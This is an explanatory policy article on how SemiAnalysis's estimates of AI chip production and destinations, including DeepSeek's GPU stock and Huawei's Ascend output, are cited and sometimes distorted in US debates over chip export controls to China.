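# How Dylan Patel's compute figures are used in AI governance debates

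## What SemiAnalysis estimates and why AI policy uses it

SemiAnalysis is a private research firm that estimates how many AI chips the world makes, who buys them and where they run. AI chips are processors built for AI calculations, and the best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Forecasters, think tanks, journalists and members of the US Congress cite the firm's figures when they argue about how fast AI will advance and whether China should be able to buy the chips. Dylan Patel started the firm alone in 2020 and is its chief executive and chief analyst, according to SemiAnalysis. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Patel said SemiAnalysis had a staff of 90, many of them engineers from the chip supply chain or former hedge fund employees. In *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed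 Sway in Silicon Valley*, a profile for the news site The Information, Brown described Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing.

Most people discover SemiAnalysis through its newsletter, which has more than 284,000 readers a month. SemiAnalysis' *The AI buildout, quantified* lists fourteen data models for investors, chipmakers and cloud companies. A newsletter subscription includes none of them, and customers have to ask the sales team for a price. Three of the models bear directly on AI policy. The *Accelerator & HBM Model* covers more than 85 chip products from 22 vendors, including Huawei and other Chinese designers, and estimates how many went to each of more than 60 buyers. The *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 sites. The third model estimates output at foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC and China's SMIC, which make chips to other companies' designs.

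### How an outsider counts chips

Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but not how many chips of each type went to each customer. Analysts have to estimate those numbers, and SemiAnalysis does so from both ends of the supply chain.

To estimate supply, SemiAnalysis starts with wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry makes chips. Each wafer holds a known number of dies, the individual pieces of processed silicon, and the fraction that work is called the yield. A packaging plant then joins the working dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Wafers, packaging capacity and HBM each limit the number of finished chips, and the lowest of these limits determines the maximum output. On the demand side, the firm separately estimates shipments of each product, then reconciles the two counts. A large gap between them points to a bottleneck or a mistake.

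Analysts can also check an estimate of chip output against company accounts. The estimate implies a certain revenue for the suppliers of memory, packaging and equipment, and their quarterly filings show whether they earned it. Yield, the share of dies that work, is harder to estimate because foundries rarely disclose it. An analyst who assumes a yield of 60 percent when the true figure is 50 percent will overstate output by a fifth.

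Data centres leave more public evidence. SemiAnalysis reads property records, building permits, utility filings and satellite images, and files freedom-of-information requests. Epoch AI, a research group that makes similar estimates publicly, uses the images to identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans, then models how much computing power that equipment could cool. Dividing a site's power capacity by the power each chip needs gives roughly the number of chips it can hold.

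### What readers can check

SemiAnalysis describes this method on its public pages, but its inputs, such as yields, packaging bookings and customer allocations, are mostly in the paid workbooks. Some of the inputs come from industry contacts whom the firm does not name.

In November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They supported this public claim with a link to the sales page of their paywalled chip model, which they said tracks the production and destination of every AI chip. The sentence doesn't specify which chips these were, or whether the gigawatts cover the chips alone or the whole data centre around them. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws 700 watts by itself and about twice that with its share of servers, networking and cooling,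 so 1.5GW could mean two million H100s if it covers only the chips, or one million if it covers the whole data centre.

Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presented publicly available evidence. China's customs office reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the product, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the US does not restrict, so Nanos and colleagues looked at price. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, about what a server full of AI chips costs, and the trade came to at least $11 billion in 2026.

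They call these statistics infallible, which is too strong, because identifying AI chips by their high price is an inference. The inference is reasonable, and it makes a good case that AI servers reach China through third countries. But it accounts for only about 0.3GW of the 1.5GW, since $11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, and each server draws roughly ten kilowatts. The rest may date from earlier years or may have come through the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source. Readers without the paid data have to trust the firm for that part.

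The firm also points to its record. When news outlets claimed that half of planned data centres were cancelled, SemiAnalysis replied that its end-of-2026 forecast for sites that large cloud companies build for themselves in North America had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. That stability does not show that the forecast is accurate.

Epoch AI offers the nearest open alternative. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports, and comes with the full datasets. Epoch AI also documents how it estimates the share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each use. But its sales data cover only five vendors, compared with SemiAnalysis's 22.

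### Why compute governance needs the numbers

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and compute governance means steering AI development by tracking or restricting access to AI chips and data centres. Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical, expensive and made in very few factories, while code and ideas are easy to copy. But regulating chips requires someone to count them.

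The US government has struggled to do this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools to China. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast with Patel among the guests, the policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich said that BIS had no baseline of where all the chips and data centres were, and compared its inspections to searching for a needle in a haystack.

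The guests had met to discuss the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan to ration chips worldwide, which set limits by chip count. An American company could ship up to about 1,700 H100s' worth of processing power to most countries with little difficulty; beyond that, a cap of about 50,000 H100s applied to each country. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026 and set a new limit in the same document. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that rents a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million points on the BIS performance scale, or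 roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each.

Both rules treat different chips as multiples of one another, and so do most analysts. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip's processing power in Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI calculates it from peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, and puts the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million. The unit is convenient but crude. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, yet it has more and faster memory than the H100, which matters a lot for running finished models. Chips also fall well short of their peak speed in real work, so SemiAnalysis sells an "effective" figure alongside the theoretical one.

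An analyst estimates that companies in Norland, an invented country subject to export controls, hold 300,000 AI chips of one type, each with half the processing power of an H100. That makes 150,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 percent of the world's compute if the world total is 10 million. According to licensing records, only 100,000 of the chips arrived legally, so the other 200,000 must have come in some other way. One politician uses the estimate to argue that the control has failed, since two thirds of Norland's chips got round it, while another uses it to argue that the control has worked, since Norland has almost none of the world's compute.

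If the analyst was wrong and Norland actually has 200,000 chips, the total falls by a third, but the number of unlicensed chips falls by half, from 200,000 to 100,000. Smuggling estimates are often made this way, by subtracting one large number from another, so an error in the count produces a proportionally larger error in the estimate.

Published analyses follow the same steps. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied Huawei's chip output by the performance of each chip and found about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia's. The research firm Rhodium Group uses such ratios to evaluate policies. Its December 2026 report, *Recursive Self-Denial*, projects that strict enforcement combined with an end to H200 sales would widen the American lead over China in available compute from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent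 from American cloud providers, the lead would shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

### Which Nvidia chips China could buy, and when

Whether a chip in China is evidence of a leak depends on the rules in force on the day it was sold, and the rules have changed often. All the chips below belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation except the A100 and A800, which are older.

- A100 and H100: legal until the US restricted them in the autumn of 2022.
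- A800 and H800: versions with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 limits. Chinese companies could buy the A800 from late 2022 and the H800 from 2023, until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023.
- H20: a much slower processor that met the 2023 limits and went on sale in 2024. The Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reported, told Nvidia three months later that they could resume.
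- H200: more powerful than any of the others. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, date the decision to allow it to 8 December 2025, on condition that the US government receive 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 Washington added a laboratory test and limited Chinese sales to half the number sold to American customers. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

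A US export licence does not guarantee that a chip reaches a Chinese data centre. According to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested. These figures are public only because a House of Representatives committee took the unusual step of releasing them. Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Much of the delay came from the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China had let in the first deliveries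 for ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that month that only about 40,000 chips had entered mainland China under the new policy. Anyone who had used the approvals to measure China's compute would have overestimated it by a factor of about twenty. Even when official data is available, analysts still have to estimate where the chips are.

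### Three readings of the figures

Supporters of tighter controls use the figures to measure how much compute China obtains despite the rules. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that many American lawmakers believe the rules are full of loopholes. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis's estimate of the GPUs available to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became part of the supporters' case that controls can work if the government enforces them.

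Supporters of selling chips to China point to estimates of Chinese production, especially Huawei's, as evidence that China is catching up anyway. They argue that a ban costs American companies revenue and helps their Chinese rivals grow faster. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, and David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, say that sales of older chips bring in money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American software.

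One can also find the figures useful without wanting policy to rest on them alone. SemiAnalysis often has the most detailed estimate available, and sometimes the only one, but few people outside the firm can test it. The firm also sells to companies with a stake in the figures and takes positions on export policy itself. On this view, an estimate is a good reason to send inspectors or demand records, but a ban or a licence should wait until someone else has reproduced the number.

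## DeepSeek's GPUs and the claim that export controls leak

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good as one that OpenAI had announced four months earlier. A week later Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors had noticed that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at less than $6 million. If that was enough to train such a model, American companies might need fewer chips than they were buying, and keeping chips from China might achieve little. The number of chips DeepSeek really had therefore mattered to the argument over export controls.

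### A stock of chips and a single training run

SemiAnalysis published its estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* on 31 January. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, for research, and for training and running models.

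The free part of the post did not explain how Patel and colleagues had arrived at 50,000, and referred readers to the firm's paid chip model. They said they were "confident" only of a much lower figure, that DeepSeek's GPU investments exceeded $500 million. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributed the 50,000 estimate to anonymous industry sources.

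DeepSeek's own numbers cover only V3's final training run. The run used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. That comes to about 1,360 hours per chip, or 57 days. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 to get its famous figure of $5.576 million, which is what the run would have cost a company that rented the chips. DeepSeek warned that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, and heise online's *DeepSeek* quoted the caveat in full.

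Both sets of figures can be true. The V3 run would have occupied about a fifth of the H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate for two months, leaving the rest for failed experiments, other models, DeepSeek's users and High-Flyer's trades. Servers also last for years and can train many models, so their purchase price isn't the cost of any one model. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* nonetheless compared the $1.6 billion with the $5.576 million and presented the larger figure as the "true costs".

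There is also good reason to believe that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. CSIS, following the analyst Ben Thompson, pointed out that much of V3's engineering works around the H800's slower links. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to do this. Researchers at the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute calculated in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s. They could not confirm that DeepSeek had used that hardware, and they had no technical evidence that it had evaded export controls. Neither argument rules out DeepSeek having many other chips.

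### How the wording changed

The 50,000 figure predates the SemiAnalysis post. Patel wrote on X in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. heise online suggested that Wang's reference to H100s was a misunderstanding, because the H100, H800 and H20 all belong to the Hopper generation.

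Counting DeepSeek's 50,000 Hopper GPUs as H100s roughly doubles the estimate of its processing power. SemiAnalysis's total of 50,000 includes 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which leaves 30,000 H20s. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's processing power, so the whole stock equals about 24,500 H100s. Patel and colleagues corrected the error in their post, noting that 50,000 Hoppers were not 50,000 H100s, "as some have claimed".

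Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, was more careful. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published just before the SemiAnalysis post, he mentioned reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips but added that no one could be certain they were true. He thought the stock was probably a mixture of chips that Washington had not yet banned, chips that had shipped before a ban and some smuggled ones. His argument for stricter controls did not depend on DeepSeek having exactly 50,000 chips. *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute, was more sceptical, calling the reports of 50,000 Hopper purchases "unsubstantiated".

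On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan congressional panel on competition with China, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which said SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek had "at least 60,000" Nvidia chips. This total correctly adds SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hoppers (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s) to the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought in 2021, which SemiAnalysis had listed separately. But SemiAnalysis had given approximate figures, and the committee presented their sum as a minimum.

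The committee went further in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). Under the label "Illicit Chip Procurement", it wrote that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". The committee's Democrats published the same sentence in *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). SemiAnalysis had described chips that two companies shared for several purposes, but a reader of the press release would think that all of them were used to build the AI.

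Journalists dropped the word "access" too. Claims Journal (2025) reported that lawmakers said DeepSeek "has" at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, while Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, wrote that it "uses" them. The difference matters legally because a company can have access to a chip by renting it abroad.

In a July 2025 letter opposing H20 sales, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) said that its April report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, had "detailed" how H20s directly enabled the development of R1. The report lists H20s among DeepSeek's chips but does not connect them to R1.

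### How many of the chips Washington had barred

The breakdown by GPU type matters more than the total for deciding whether export controls leaked. The table applies the rules in force when DeepSeek or High-Flyer probably acquired each type.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? |
|---|---:|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
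| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

On these figures, Washington had barred 10,000 of the 60,000 chips, or one in six. The number of barred chips would rise if some of the H800s arrived after October 2023. It would fall if DeepSeek was renting some of the H100s abroad, which the rules then allowed. However, heise online described SemiAnalysis's 10,000 H100s as coming from the grey market.

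The committee wrote instead that DeepSeek reportedly used "tens of thousands" of chips that were "currently restricted". This was accurate in April 2025 because the Trump administration had just imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which meant that all four types of chip needed one. But a restriction imposed in April does not make a January purchase illegal, and H20s make up half of the total.

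The one-in-six figure may still understate the importance of the H100s. They supply about two fifths of the processing power in the estimated Hopper stock, because the more numerous H20s are much slower. If SemiAnalysis was right about the H100s, smuggling could have given DeepSeek a large part of its training capacity. The H100 count is also the hardest of the four numbers to check. DeepSeek and High-Flyer have written openly about their A100s and H800s, but admitting to H100s in China would mean admitting that someone had broken American law.

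The committee had other grounds for suspecting smuggling. Nvidia billed a large share of its sales to Singapore (18 percent of revenue in its latest financial year, according to CSIS) but shipped only about 2 percent there. Singapore's police had raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors had charged three of them. The committee said the charges concerned illegal exports to DeepSeek, though the Reuters headline it cited refers only to fraud charges that media had linked to Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether DeepSeek had imported restricted chips through Singapore.

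CSIS's research makes the suspicion more plausible. Its industry sources said large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. Reporters from The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of Chinese transactions worth more than $100 million. At roughly $30,000 per chip, 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, so a few such networks could have supplied DeepSeek with all of them, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek obtained them.

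### Late rules and smuggled chips

Controls can also leak without anyone breaking them. The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a compliant product. Instead, Nvidia blew electrical fuses on finished A100s to slow their links without reducing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. The H800 needed only a minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China over roughly that year, although not all of them were AI chips.

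Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis also attributed DeepSeek's large cluster to timing, writing that "The lag in export controls is the key". Their breakdown supports this, since 40,000 of the 50,000 Hoppers were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had designed to fit the rules. The lag explains most of the stock better than smuggling does, though smuggling remains the most likely explanation for any H100s in China.

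The two problems call for different remedies. More inspectors could catch smuggled H100s, whereas faster rules would have stopped Nvidia's legal sales of H800s. The committee recommended both, asking for controls on the H20 and more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, argued that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably violated a separate rule against using American chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. A Chinese company could break that rule with chips it had bought legally.

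Nvidia told the committee that it followed the government's directions "to the letter". It said that products billed to Singapore went to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, and not to China. This reasonably explains the gap between billing and shipping, because companies often pay through a Singapore office, but it doesn't rule out a later resale to China.

DeepSeek did not respond to reporters' questions about the committee's findings. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which appeared the following month, repeated that the company had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. That figure covers one training run, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the larger estimate.

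### What came out afterwards

In a letter to the commerce secretary on 28 January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), revealed that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, at a time when DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist. He cited internal records that Nvidia had given the committee, and quoted an internal Nvidia statement that V3 had needed 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. Nvidia may simply have taken this figure from DeepSeek, which had published it in almost the same words. The letter gives no total for DeepSeek's chips and does not mention H100s. Moolenaar complains that DeepSeek achieved so much on H800s, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that the company had needed 60,000 chips.

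The evidence of restricted chips is stronger for DeepSeek's later models. In December 2025 The Information reported, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, which succeeded the Hopper generation and which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. According to Bloomberg's summary of the report, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies installed the chips in data centres outside China, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Nvidia said the scheme "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly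 trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* added technical evidence in November 2026. Before training begins, a computer fills a model with random numbers, and the pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. Will DePue, who wrote the analysis, recovered these traces from DeepSeek's published models and searched for hardware that would reproduce them. V3 matched Hopper, while both versions of V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, matched Blackwell. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

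This is good evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells, and much better than an unnamed source. It does not establish that anyone smuggled them, because the method cannot show where a chip is, and DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells in a country such as Malaysia. It also cannot settle the argument about the H100s, because the H100 and H800 leave identical traces.

DePue also estimated how many chips each training run used, based on the model's size and the amount of training data. The estimate for V3 is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. For the larger version of V4, it is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. These estimates cover single runs, and DeepSeek's total number of chips could be many times higher.

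There is still little evidence about that total. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* described DeepSeek as having limited computing resources for serving users, and noted that it offered one of the shortest context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once) among major providers. DeepSeek may have had fewer than 50,000 GPUs, or it may have been keeping most of them for research. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined leaked answers that Liang gave to investors, and calculated that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips would equal about 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwells. The calculation leaves out any Nvidia chips DeepSeek has, so it cannot be used to update the 2025 estimate.

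SemiAnalysis has since put more emphasis on smuggling, which Nanos and colleagues called "undeniable" in December 2026. They were describing China as a whole, and their customs data cannot show how many chips reached DeepSeek.

### Records that would settle the count

An investigator would need to know how many chips there are, when each was bought and where it is. Purchase contracts and invoices from DeepSeek, High-Flyer and their suppliers would show whether the H800s arrived before October 2023. Rental agreements would show which chips are in China and which are abroad. Electricity bills for the data centres would show the maximum number of chips that could have been running there.

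American investigators can't easily obtain most of these records from China, but they can demand others from Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips. The committee began in April 2025 by asking Nvidia to identify customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Investigators could then try to match the chips' serial numbers with machines in the customers' data centres. They would have to inspect the chips themselves, because The Information found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before inspections.

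SemiAnalysis could help by disclosing, without naming its sources, whether its evidence for the 10,000 H100s came from invoices or someone's recollection, and whether the chips were in China. The committee also proposed that exporters install location verification on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. That would make future counts easier, but it would not locate the H100s that DeepSeek may already have had in January 2025.

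## Huawei's output and the dispute over selling chips to China

DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips. How much Washington gains by withholding such chips depends partly on how many China can make itself. The biggest Chinese supplier is Huawei, which sells AI chips under the name Ascend. SemiAnalysis has estimated the power of Huawei's flagship machine, which looks impressive, and the number of chips Huawei can produce, which looks much less so.

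### One machine, two arguments

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. The chips fill 12 racks, and network switches fill another four. The system delivers about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), which SemiAnalysis called almost double the output of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each Ascend is a third as fast as a Blackwell, but Huawei uses more than five times as many.

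CloudMatrix also draws 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72, or 2.5 times as much per calculation. Those ratios imply it is about 1.6 times as fast, so "almost double" somewhat overstates its speed. SemiAnalysis did not think the electricity would hold Huawei back, because China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has.

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that White House officials had focused on CloudMatrix when they approved H200 sales. The officials had found that it performed as well as the NVL72, and had considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, quoted the report three days later in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The passages he quoted do not give a source for the officials' figures, so they do not show that the White House used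 SemiAnalysis.

Moolenaar used SemiAnalysis's work to oppose the sales. He cited its CloudMatrix post for the number of chips in the machine, and quoted the post's line that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints". That line is the heading of a passage on why Huawei can use a design that draws so much power. Moolenaar used it to argue that China is short of chips, and that total computing power matters more than the speed of one machine.

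The dispute is mainly about how many chips Huawei can produce, because comparing one CloudMatrix with one NVL72 shows that Huawei can build a very fast machine but not how many. Each CloudMatrix uses 384 chips, so 300,000 chips would make about 780 machines, and three million would make about 7,800.

### From dies and memory to finished chips

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated production by counting parts. A 910C contains two processor dies and 128 gigabytes of HBM, or eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese companies had stockpiled. The older 910B needs one die and half the memory.

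Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, by ordering through another company, Sophgo. In April SemiAnalysis had calculated that these would be enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected the supply to run out by mid-2026, but thought China's own foundry, SMIC, would have ample capacity to replace it by then. The September post puts the output of 20,000 SMIC wafers at "millions of Ascend die per month", which must be a mistake. A wafer has room for about 100 dies of this size, so 20,000 wafers would produce about two million if every die worked, and many do not. SemiAnalysis probably meant millions per year.

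Memory was scarcer. SemiAnalysis estimated that China had acquired 13 million HBM stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Seven million of those arrived in December 2024, after the US announced new controls but before they took full effect. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. That is the maximum for the entire stockpile, not a forecast for one year, and it assumes that Huawei received every stack and ruined none.

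SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. It expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year. In 2026 Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's main memory maker, which SemiAnalysis thought could produce about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It estimated that Huawei could make more than five million with unlimited memory. The officials' "few million" is therefore close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for unlimited memory and about ten times its estimate for the memory it expected Huawei to have.

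SemiAnalysis's own totals suggest that the stockpile should have lasted longer. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have used about eight million stacks, leaving five million, enough for another 600,000 910Cs. Some of those stacks probably went to other companies or were lost in packaging. Epoch AI later allowed a fifth for other companies and a fifth for packaging losses, and still calculated that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stockpiled memory for another 280,000 910Cs.

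### Rival counts for 2025

The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000 chips, a figure that SemiAnalysis called "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI collected the competing estimates, including one from the research firm Bernstein, for its chip sales dataset.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – |
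| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's higher count of 910Cs because SemiAnalysis gave far more detail and knows the semiconductor industry better. Those are sensible reasons to trust one forecaster over another, but they don't verify the count. Epoch AI's own figure is largely SemiAnalysis's, rounded, so it isn't independent evidence.

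Epoch AI also suggested that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. That would explain the low figure only if the department ignored where the memory was made, because China made almost no HBM in 2025. The department more plausibly counted chips with Chinese dies and foreign memory.

### How the 2026 forecast has held up

In a 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, five times the top of SemiAnalysis's range. Almost all of the difference comes from their assumptions about where Huawei gets its memory.

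| Source of memory | Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 chips | SemiAnalysis's view in September 2025 |
|---|---:|---|
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 chips |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 280,000 | Gone by the end of 2025 |
| HBM smuggled in 2025 and 2026 | 230,000 | Excluded |
| Slower memory | 750,000 | Unsuitable for leading models |

SemiAnalysis's estimate for Chinese HBM has held up, but its agreement with Epoch AI's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also assumed a newer chip, the 950DT, with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 128, so its estimate implies about a quarter less memory in total.

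SemiAnalysis stated that its forecast assumed no smuggling, so the 230,000 chips in that row are not a forecasting error. But policymakers can't rely on a forecast that leaves out smuggling to know how many chips Huawei will have. SemiAnalysis had exposed one smuggling route, in which a Taiwanese company attached Samsung's HBM to cheap dummy chips so that Chinese buyers could remove the HBM later.

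SemiAnalysis correctly saw slower memory as a handicap, but wrongly concluded that Huawei would not build many chips with it. When a chip runs an AI model, it first processes the user's prompt, then generates the answer piece by piece. Generating the answer needs much faster memory than processing the prompt. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, probably with a type of memory that CXMT already made in bulk, and kept its scarce HBM for chips that generate answers.

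In Epoch AI's figures, 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips have HBM, slightly fewer than the 805,000 SemiAnalysis counted for 2025. SemiAnalysis's prediction that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 may therefore prove true for chips with HBM, which are the kind it had in mind. But the 950PRs add a lot of processing power, and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's total output rise from 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026.

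Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is also an estimate. Its count of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure "highly speculative" because it counted unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as HBM sales and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. The Wall Street Journal also reported a total of 1.5 million, but as the number Huawei expected to ship.

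Reports from late 2026 support the idea of a shortage. In September, Peddie (2026) wrote in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei had admitted it could not meet demand. In November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high, or CXMT and its smaller rival XMC may be making more than outsiders can see, or some of the memory could be foreign.

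### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

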